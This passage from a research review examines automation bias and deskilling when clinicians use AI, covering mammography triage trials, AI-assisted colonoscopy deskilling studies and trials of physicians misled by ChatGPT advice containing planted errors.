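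Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. It is not yet known how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women with cancer.

The researchers put an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the software. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual one for the rest. Vara's viewer at first lacked a zoom function that they wanted for difficult cases, and the viewers could not easily display each other's annotations. This caused a serious selection problem, because the group without AI contained a larger share of suspicious mammograms.

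To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given which two radiologists read it and whether the software had tagged it normal. They then gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
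| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After the correction, radiologists using AI found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled about the same number of women. Before the correction, the AI group's recall rate was 16% higher, so the finding on recalls depends heavily on the correction. The correction works only if the pair of radiologists and the tag account for whatever influenced the choice of viewer. Also adjusting for age and breast density made no difference, and an analysis with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no effect, as expected. These checks make the result more credible, but random assignment would have avoided the problem.

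PRAIM also provides limited evidence on how radiologists treat mammograms that AI tags as normal. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the group without AI, they found 25 among 107,164 such examinations, or 0.23 per 1,000. Too much trust in the tag would produce a difference like this. But radiologists recalled slightly more of the women with normal tags in the AI group (12.3 per 1,000, against 10.8), which is hard to explain by complacency. These figures are uncorrected, the numbers of cancers are small, and some radiologists in the group without AI may have seen the tag before they switched viewers.

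Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert. Normal mammograms may be quicker to read even without a tag, but the researchers could not measure reading times without AI. If easy mammograms are quicker to read in Sweden too, MASAI's 44% reduction in readings probably saved less than 44% of radiologists' time.

### Where radiologists look

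Eye tracking can show whether AI changes how radiologists search a mammogram. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer, with and without a newer version of Transpara.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast covered by the reader's gaze | 11.1% | 9.5% |
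| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Total reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |

With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast and spent longer on the lesions. The changes in reading time, sensitivity and specificity were not statistically significant. But the area under the curve, which measures how well readers rank women with cancer above women without it (1 is perfect), rose significantly from 0.93 to 0.97.

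The researchers call this a more efficient search, which is true for cancers that the AI marks, but the same habit makes readers less likely to find a cancer it leaves unmarked. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. A low score could equally reassure them about a mammogram with cancer.

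A narrower search probably does not fully explain such misses. In the British eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers' eye movements changed far less than their sensitivity when the AI missed a cancer. The readers may have looked at many of the cancers and dismissed them, which would mean the missing prompt affected their threshold more than their search.

Radiologists can also trust the AI too little. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial by Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School, who pointed out that the AI alone did better than the 12 radiologists using it. The radiologists would have done better on those mammograms if they had deferred to the AI more.

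### Less experienced readers and single reading

Sixteen radiologists read the mammograms in MASAI, and all but two had more than five years' experience, according to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026). The trial therefore provides little evidence about less experienced readers, a limitation that the researchers acknowledge.

Inexperience would matter most for the low-scoring mammograms, because nobody else checks the radiologist's decision on them. In the invented example, readers who search as before find 34 of the 85 low-scoring cancers. If less experienced readers found only 17 and did as well as experienced readers on the high-scoring cancers, the pathway would miss 99 cancers, six more than two experienced readers without AI. But less experienced readers might gain more from the marks on high-scoring cancers, and two people would still read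 those mammograms. A trial with such readers could therefore find that AI triage increases or reduces missed cancers.

MASAI also does not justify having only one radiologist read each mammogram with AI, because two people read the highest-scoring tenth, which probably contained most of the cancers. Adding AI to a programme that already uses only one reader would not remove a reader, so the benefit could be larger than in Sweden, but MASAI did not test this.

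A British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated replacing the second reader with Google's mammography AI. Using 115,973 past mammograms, the researchers estimated that the programme would find 17.7% more cancers with 32% less reading time. But the human readers had never seen the AI's output, so the simulation could not include automation bias. When the researchers ran the AI at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they found that the data had shifted and they needed to reset the AI's threshold. In a pathway like MASAI's, an unnoticed shift could send more cancers to a single reader with a reassuring score.

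Some researchers have gone further and removed the human reader from low-risk examinations. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women in which radiologists left about two thirds of the examinations unread. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal in PRAIM, the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the group without AI, with 15% fewer recalls. It would have missed the 20 cancers, out of 1,679, that radiologists found despite the tag. Leaving mammograms unread removes the risk that a radiologist will defer to the AI, but it also means that no radiologist can correct the AI's mistakes.

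Both MASAI and PRAIM recorded how radiologists worked soon after AI was introduced. Eisemann and colleagues think radiologists may respond differently as they get used to it. Most of the Swedish radiologists had years of experience before the trial began. MASAI covered a single screening round and did not test how well they read mammograms without AI afterwards.

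## Polyp detection in colonoscopy before, during and after AI use

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist checks the large bowel for cancers and for growths that could become cancers. The endoscopist pushes a flexible camera to the far end of the bowel, searches the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera, and can remove most growths on the spot. Three research groups have measured how well endoscopists perform without an AI tool they have become used to.

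### Adenomas and the adenoma detection rate

A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining. Many are harmless, including most hyperplastic polyps. Adenomas are polyps that can slowly turn into cancer, and doctors call them advanced if they are at least 10 mm across or look high-risk under a microscope. Sessile serrated lesions can also become cancerous, and endoscopists easily overlook them because they are often flat and pale. In *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos (2026) estimate that 15–30% of bowel cancers develop from serrated growths and that colonoscopy misses 22–26% of adenomas.

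Researchers estimate how many adenomas endoscopists miss by examining the same patients twice. Hospitals cannot do this routinely, so they track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, cite evidence that each percentage-point increase in this rate is associated with about a 3% lower risk of interval cancer (cancer diagnosed between colonoscopies). For screening, the American endoscopy society sets a minimum rate of 35% and the European society sets one of 25%.

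The detection rate differs from sensitivity because it also depends on the patients:

detection rate = share of patients with an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the endoscopist finds one

A change in patients can lower the adenoma detection rate even when the endoscopist is as skilled as before. If 40% of patients have an adenoma and the endoscopist finds one in 75% of those patients, the detection rate is 30%. It drops to 24% if the endoscopist finds one in only 60% of those patients, or if the endoscopist is as good as before but only 32% of patients have an adenoma. The rate also counts a tiny adenoma the same as a large one and ignores every adenoma after a patient's first.

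Detection software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, sometimes also playing a sound. The endoscopist then decides whether the spot is a polyp and whether to remove it. The software cannot mark a polyp that the camera never shows, such as one behind a fold, so the endoscopist still has to expose the whole lining.

### Who finds more adenomas with the software on

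In most randomised trials, the software improved polyp detection. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients. The three commercial systems with the best evidence raised the detection rate by a relative 15% to 26%. Studies of routine practice had generally found little or no benefit until the US Veterans Health Administration ran a much larger one.

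*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly chosen facilities that the agency equipped with GI Genius with 97 others, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the equipped facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a gain of 4.9 percentage points for the equipped facilities relative to the rest. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 1.22 times as high with the software available (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.28).

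According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, endoscopists at every level of detection gained about equally from the software, though Dominitz had expected those with low rates to gain the most. Years of experience made no difference. Among endoscopists who started below 40%, 55% of users reached that level, as did 20% of non-users, which means some low rates improved without AI.

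The researchers did not know which examinations used the software. In a survey of 124 endoscopists at the equipped facilities, about three quarters reported using it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up examinations, so using it may have a somewhat larger effect than having it available.

A German trial with very experienced endoscopists found no clear benefit from AI assistance. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 914 patients to colonoscopy with or without the AI program EndoMind (*Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*). All ten endoscopists had performed more than 10,000 colonoscopies, according to heise online's *Colonoscopy study*. They found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with the software and 32.9% without it.

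The confidence interval for that 1.6-point difference runs from −4.5 to 7.7, which includes the gain among the US veterans. Lux and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a nine-point gain, and they estimate that confirming a gain as small as theirs would take more than 6,000 patients per group. The four endoscopists with the lowest unaided rates gained the most, 5.9 points, but that estimate is even less certain (−7.9 to 19.3).

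Experience seemed to matter more for serrated lesions in a trial of 1,373 people described in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*. Adenoma detection was almost the same with and without software (54.7% and 53.9%), but detection of sessile serrated lesions rose from 6.0% to 9.0% with it. The gain came from endoscopists who had done fewer than 10,000 colonoscopies. Those who had done more found these lesions in 7.0% of patients with the software and 7.5% without it. Detection of serrated lesions did not rise in the veterans' study.

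The evidence for less experienced endoscopists is more consistent. Altal and colleagues pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, in which the endoscopists ranged from complete novices to independent doctors with fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies. The software raised the adenoma detection rate by 6.9 percentage points (2.7 to 11.0), so endoscopists found adenomas in about one more patient for every 15 examined. Within this range of experience, the gain did not shrink steadily as experience grew. When the researchers left out the trial of independent doctors, trainees were still 1.16 times as likely to find an adenoma with the software as without it (1.01 to 1.33).

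### Small adenomas and harmless polyps

Most of the extra adenomas found with the software are small. Sánchez describes an early trial of 685 patients in which the software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, mainly because endoscopists found more adenomas under 10 mm. In the EndoMind trial, endoscopists found 261 adenomas with the software and 264 without it, but more of those found with it were under 6 mm (193 against 162). They found 29 advanced adenomas with the software and 41 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the trainee trials that reported advanced adenomas, endoscopists found them in 9.0% of patients when they used the software and 9.3% when they didn't.

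The link between detection rates and later cancer came from studies of endoscopists working without AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to a journal, argues that a high rate probably protected patients because it reflected a thorough inspection of the bowel. Software that points out tiny adenomas already in view could raise the rate without making the inspection more thorough. The extra detections might prevent fewer cancers than the earlier studies would suggest.

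One large study of US health records does suggest that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces interval cancer. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports that the rate with AI was nearly half the earlier rate. But according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*, the researchers compared patients from 2015–2019 with patients from 2022–2025, when hospitals were adopting AI. Any other improvement in colonoscopy between those years could have contributed. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, points to a large study called ACCEPT to show whether the software reduces bowel cancer and deaths from it.

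The software also leads endoscopists to remove more harmless polyps. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that they removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps and that examinations took only about nine seconds longer. Each unnecessary removal adds a laboratory test and can worry the patient without preventing cancer.

Trainees may be especially likely to remove harmless polyps. In a Hong Kong trial that Altal and colleagues include, trainees with fewer than 500 colonoscopies removed tissue with no potential for cancer at a rate of 52.1% with the software and 35.0% without it. Their adenoma detection rate rose by about 13 points, less than the 17-point rise in needless removals.

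Experienced endoscopists seem to dismiss more of the unhelpful boxes. In the veterans' study, endoscopists did not remove more harmless tissue, although half of those surveyed complained of too many false alerts. In the trial of 1,373 people, removal of harmless tissue rose only from 13.4% to 14.7%, which could be chance. These studies used different software and patients, so they offer only indirect evidence that training protects against false alarms.

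Medical bodies have weighed the software's benefits and drawbacks differently. Lux and colleagues note that guidance in the British Medical Journal recommends against it, while the European endoscopy society weakly recommends it. Heise online reports that the American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation.

### A fall in unaided detection in Poland

The main evidence for deskilling comes from four Polish centres taking part in ACCEPT. From late 2021, their equipment automatically switched AI on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided diagnostic colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies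 and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

The endoscopists' adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89). If each point changes the risk of interval cancer by 3%, a six-point fall would raise that risk by about 20%. However, the endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 and 0.062), so they may have missed mostly smaller ones.

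Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists had come to rely on AI and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they used AI. But they had no record of how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, so they could not check whether the search had become more hurried.

Other changes at the centres could also explain the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and that busier doctors may find less. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Both figures count only diagnostic colonoscopies, some of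 which replaced screening, so the total workload may have grown much less than these figures did.

The suspension is a bigger problem for comparing the patients. Those in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, and the records lacked a reason for the examination in 37% of cases overall. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for age and sex, but not for unrecorded differences between people from the waiting list and earlier patients.

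Detection was also lower in AI-assisted examinations than before AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. In the three months after AI arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 AI-assisted examinations, compared with 28.4% of examinations before it. Different patients or a heavier workload would reduce detection both with and without AI. Deskilling could do so only if it reduced detection by more than the software increased it.

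Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that randomised trials may overestimate the benefit of AI. In most trials, the same endoscopists work with AI on some patients and without it on others, and using AI may weaken their unaided work. This cannot explain the result of the veterans' study, because the comparison facilities had no devices and detection at the equipped facilities rose above its earlier level.

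The fall was also uneven across endoscopists and centres. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have been about 26.4%, so they account for roughly two thirds of the fall. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could be responsible.

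Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. In a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this kind of change "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who trust the software to spot polyps may put less effort into scanning the screen and more into exposing the lining and judging what they find. The distinction doesn't help a patient examined without AI, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

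### Three years of unaided examinations in Japan

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline over a much longer period. It followed endoscopists at one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the examination units had AI. The study matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

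They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that shows whether performance is drifting. In its simplest form:

*S*ₙ = *S*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ − *p*

Here *x*ₙ is 1 if the endoscopist finds an adenoma in the *n*th patient and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the target detection rate. The line stays level while endoscopists meet the target and would turn downwards if they lost skill. In unaided examinations, endoscopists who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced kept improving, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

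A trend line like this shows the direction of change but, unlike the Polish confidence interval, it doesn't give a range for the size of a possible loss. Endoscopists can also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide some deskilling. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to compare them with similar endoscopists who never used AI.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, calls the results reassuring but notes that the study took place at one centre and included no beginners, and that some of the researchers had developed the software. The editorial also wrongly attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced endoscopists, since everyone in the Polish study was experienced.

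The letter on AI-supported detection also notes that, in the Japanese data, endoscopists found adenomas of 6 mm or more and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, and cancers more than twice as often. It suggests that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so the patients examined without AI may have been sicker in ways the matching did not capture. In the randomised EndoMind trial, by contrast, endoscopists found five malignant polyps with the software and one without it.

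### Before, during and after AI in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics in Norway. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies, and six had performed more than 1,000.

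The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure tracks the adenoma detection rate and also includes serrated lesions. But the endoscopists judged polyp size by eye, and the measure does not require laboratory confirmation of the polyp type.

| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
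| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Odds ratio, inexperienced (95% interval) | – | 1.43 (1.11–1.84) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| Odds ratio, experienced (95% interval) | – | 0.92 (0.76–1.12) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The odds ratios compare each phase with the period before AI. Only the inexperienced endoscopists clearly did better with the software on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced ones may have been less willing to use it effectively, and some endoscopists found its sound disturbing. After the researchers removed the software, neither group's performance differed detectably from its performance before AI.

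The inexperienced group's rate was higher in the last phase (36.3%) than in the first mostly because of who did the examinations, so it is weak evidence that part of the gain lasted. Three endoscopists with below-average rates performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, while the other four performed between 82 and 132 each. If all seven had repeated their initial rates, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. The odds ratio of 1.03 accounts for these differences between endoscopists.

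The Norwegian study does not rule out a drop in detection of about five percentage points. At the lower limits of its confidence intervals, detection rates would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23% for experienced endoscopists and from 31.9% to about 27% for inexperienced ones. The Norwegian results therefore do not contradict the Polish ones. For example, a fall from 28% to about 24% would fit the confidence intervals for experienced endoscopists in both studies, although the two used different measures.

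In the Norwegian study, extra practice could have hidden a decline in detection among the inexperienced endoscopists. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so this group had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first. Pedersen and colleagues cite evidence that trainees' detection rates change little after about 300 colonoscopies, so this is less of a concern for those who had already passed that number.

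Patients in the last phase were also older (median age 61 instead of 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15.1% instead of 25.8%). Endoscopists found polyps more often in older patients and less often in those with the disease, so detection should have risen somewhat even if skill stayed the same. The odds ratios for the last phase do not adjust for these differences.

The Polish and Norwegian researchers also measured unaided work at different times. In Poland, AI-free days alternated with AI days, while in Norway endoscopists had permanently stopped using the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and fade once endoscopists stop using AI. Their figures average the whole last phase, so a dip in the first few weeks would barely affect them. But timing alone does not explain the different results, because the Japanese endoscopists' unaided detection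 did not fall even though their centre was still using AI.

The Polish design is closer to a hospital's software failing for a day, and the Norwegian design is closer to a hospital stopping its use altogether. Neither study can show whether AI causes never-skilling, since even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

### A European curriculum for using AI

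The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published training recommendations for doctors who use AI, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. The lead author, Yuichi Mori, also worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues recommend that endoscopists become competent in standard procedures, learn the basic principles of AI, learn to recognise the biases that arise when people work with it, and avoid relying on it too much. They also recommend that departments keep monitoring performance measures after introducing AI.

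Mori and colleagues reached these recommendations through a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions over several rounds until they broadly agree. They had little direct evidence to draw on. Uri Kopylov, who co-wrote the curriculum, and colleagues warned in a letter about the Polish study that the guidelines that societies were developing rested on scarce evidence.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend recording results with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off, so that the software does not hide a decline in skill.

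## Language-model advice to physicians trained to check it

The European curriculum is based on the assumption that doctors who understand how AI fails will rely on it more sensibly. In a trial in Pakistan, physicians who had already taken a course on checking AI advice received wrong advice from ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (software that generates text in reply to a written request). Sánchez suggests that such models may worsen automation bias because their fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than the advice deserves, but found no study that tested this directly.

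### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences describe the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026). They tested 44 physicians between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

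Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half. According to the trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant but detectable by trained doctors.

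| | Unaltered advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The unadjusted differences between the groups are 11.6 and 14.4 points. The adjusted differences are a statistical model's estimates of the gaps between otherwise similar groups. Adjustment widened both gaps, so the physicians who saw errors probably had a small advantage in other respects.

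Participants listed three possible diagnoses with findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The top diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the most accurate answer, 9 if it was reasonable and none if it was wrong. No other item earned more than one point. If each listed diagnosis could earn one point for plausibility, one for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, and each next step could earn one, the maximum was 30 points and the top diagnosis accounted for 60% of it. A physician who accepted a wrong top diagnosis but answered everything else perfectly would have scored 40%.

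The two rows of the table are therefore largely the same result, because with those weights the fall in the score for the top diagnosis accounts for 11 of the 14 points lost overall. The other three points come from a fall of about 7.5 points on the rest of the answers, so scores for physicians' lists of possibilities, evidence and next steps fell much less than scores for their final choice. The spread of the scores implies that the graders almost never gave half marks, so physicians chose a wrong top diagnosis in about one case in ten with unaltered advice and nearly one in four with the planted errors.

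The average over all six cases understates the effect, because only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted score for the top diagnosis fell by about 37 points on the flawed cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Wrong advice could not mislead physicians who never read it, so the fall among those who did was probably larger, perhaps around 50 points.

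As in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, no group worked without advice, so these falls include the effect of losing useful advice, which can be large. In an earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians averaged 71.4% with access to a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. Physicians whose advice was wrong half the time may therefore still have done better than they would have with none. But the cases and marking may have differed between the two trials, so comparing their scores cannot confirm this.

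### Whether the training helped

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. It cannot show whether the training reduced the harm, because every participant had it. That would require a second number:

protection from training = fall among untrained physicians − fall among trained physicians

The 14-point fall is known only for trained physicians, so it doesn't show whether the course helped. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, the course prevented almost half of the loss. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost ten, it increased the loss.

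To test whether training reduces the drop in diagnostic accuracy caused by wrong advice, researchers would need to compare trained and untrained physicians, with and without planted errors in the advice. They would have to assign the training at random, because doctors who sign up for a 20-hour AI course may already differ from those who don't. Qazi and colleagues measured the drop only in trained physicians. Measuring the difference in the drop between trained and untrained physicians with the same precision would take about four times as many participants, or roughly 180.

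The earlier trial also could not measure the effect of training, because the physicians without the language model had taken the training too. Its adjusted gain of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2) is the effect of giving trained physicians access to the model, so it does not by itself support the trial's conclusion that AI education is critically needed.

In an American trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for up to six written cases. None of them received explicit training in using ChatGPT, according to Advisory Board (2024). The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not significant, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points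 higher than the physicians using conventional resources.

Training may not explain all of the difference between the trained Pakistani physicians' gain of 27.5 points and the untrained American physicians' gain of two. The Pakistani physicians started from 43% and the Americans from 74%, so the Pakistani physicians had much more room to improve. The trials also used different versions of the model.

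Even if training explains part of the larger gain, it may have worked by making physicians more willing to accept the model's advice. The untrained American physicians missed out on most of the model's advantage, which suggests that they relied on it too little. A course that corrects this could leave physicians just as likely to follow wrong advice, or more likely. Neither Pakistani trial had an untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course made physicians better at telling good advice from bad.

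### If the advice had come from a colleague

In a reply to the 2026 trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague would also mislead physicians. The trial had no group that received the same errors attributed to a person, so it cannot show that physicians gave the advice extra weight because it came from a machine.

A later randomised study of internal medicine faculty supports the objection. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from AI or from a specialist.

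Physicians show automation bias when they trust a machine more than its reliability warrants, even if they would trust a colleague just as much. The patient is no better off in that case. The comparison with colleagues matters more for the remedy, because if physicians accept plausible advice from anyone, a course about language models addresses only part of the problem.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also argue that the right response to advice depends on whether the physician or the model is more accurate and whether they make the same errors. Suppose a physician working alone is right in 60 of 100 cases and a model is right in 85. The table shows three ways their errors could overlap.

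| Of 100 cases | Physician also misses every case the model gets wrong | Errors unrelated | No shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Only the physician wrong | 25 | 34 | 40 |
| Only the model wrong | 0 | 9 | 15 |
| **Right if the physician always defers** | **85** | **85** | **85** |
| **Right if the physician always picks the better answer** | **85** | **94** | **100** |

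This physician does far better by always deferring to the model than by working alone, however much their errors overlap. Checking the model's advice adds no correct diagnoses if the physician would have missed the same cases as the model, and up to 15 if their errors never coincide.

Because the researchers in Lahore chose errors that trained doctors should be able to catch, their trial resembles the last column, where vigilance helps most. A model's own mistakes may occur more often in cases that the physician also gets wrong. There is some evidence that the overlap is far from complete. According to the university's own account of the earlier trial (LUMS), physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, in which the AI seemed to have missed warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances. But a higher score on a case does not always mean a better diagnosis, because the marks also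 cover evidence and next steps.

The physicians who saw planted errors had little chance to learn how far to trust the advice. It was wrong in half of their cases, which would have been good reason for suspicion if they had known, but six cases without feedback were too few for them to find out. From previous experience, they probably expected ChatGPT to be much more reliable.

### Claims about experienced physicians

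Massimo Ciccozzi and Francesco Branda of the Campus Bio-Medico university drew a more alarming conclusion in a letter to *NEJM AI*, which published the trial. They told LaPresse, an Italian news agency, that physicians with more than ten years' experience were more vulnerable to the wrong advice than younger colleagues.

That claim is based on very few people. Only 22 physicians in the trial saw planted errors, and only some of them had over ten years' experience. If eight did, for example, they would have given 24 answers to flawed cases in total.

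Such a subgroup comparison is too imprecise to reveal much. The trial's confidence interval for the fall among all physicians extends 5.7 points in either direction. A comparison of the falls in two subgroups is about twice as uncertain, even if the subgroups are equal in size. A difference of less than about 11 points between experienced and inexperienced physicians could therefore easily be due to chance, and 11 points is most of the overall effect. Experience was also not assigned at random, so the experienced physicians may have had less practice with chatbots or worked in different fields.

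"More vulnerable" can also mean either a larger drop in accuracy or lower accuracy after wrong advice. In the Swedish experiment on ear infections, wrong advice lowered the most experienced doctors' accuracy by the most percentage points, but they remained the most accurate group.

Other research on language models does not support a general rule that experience makes physicians more vulnerable:

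- Qazi and colleagues predicted the reverse in the 2025 protocol for their next trial, expecting less experienced physicians to show more automation bias.
- Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians mostly withstood wrong advice, and more experienced ones did so better.
- *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, concludes that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI output, as several imaging experiments had found.
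- In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians at four levels of experience judged five cases. Specialists in blood diseases did better than the others at first, but the differences between levels were no longer significant after everyone had seen a model's suggestions. With seven physicians at each level, sizeable differences could have gone undetected.

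Branda also told LaPresse that AI training does not protect physicians and sometimes exposes them more, because feeling competent makes them less vigilant. This could be true, but the trial cannot show it because all the physicians in it were trained. Ciccozzi and Branda would rather change how hospitals work than add more training. They propose independent audits, stress tests before a system goes into use, and compulsory review of high-risk decisions. The case for these measures does not depend on experienced physicians being the most vulnerable.

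### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

The Lahore group's next trial tested a warning shown at the moment of decision. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without two cues. Both groups judged six cases, three with deliberate errors in the recommendations. All the physicians saw the same prepared text and could not question the model, so they could not use any prompting skills they had learned.

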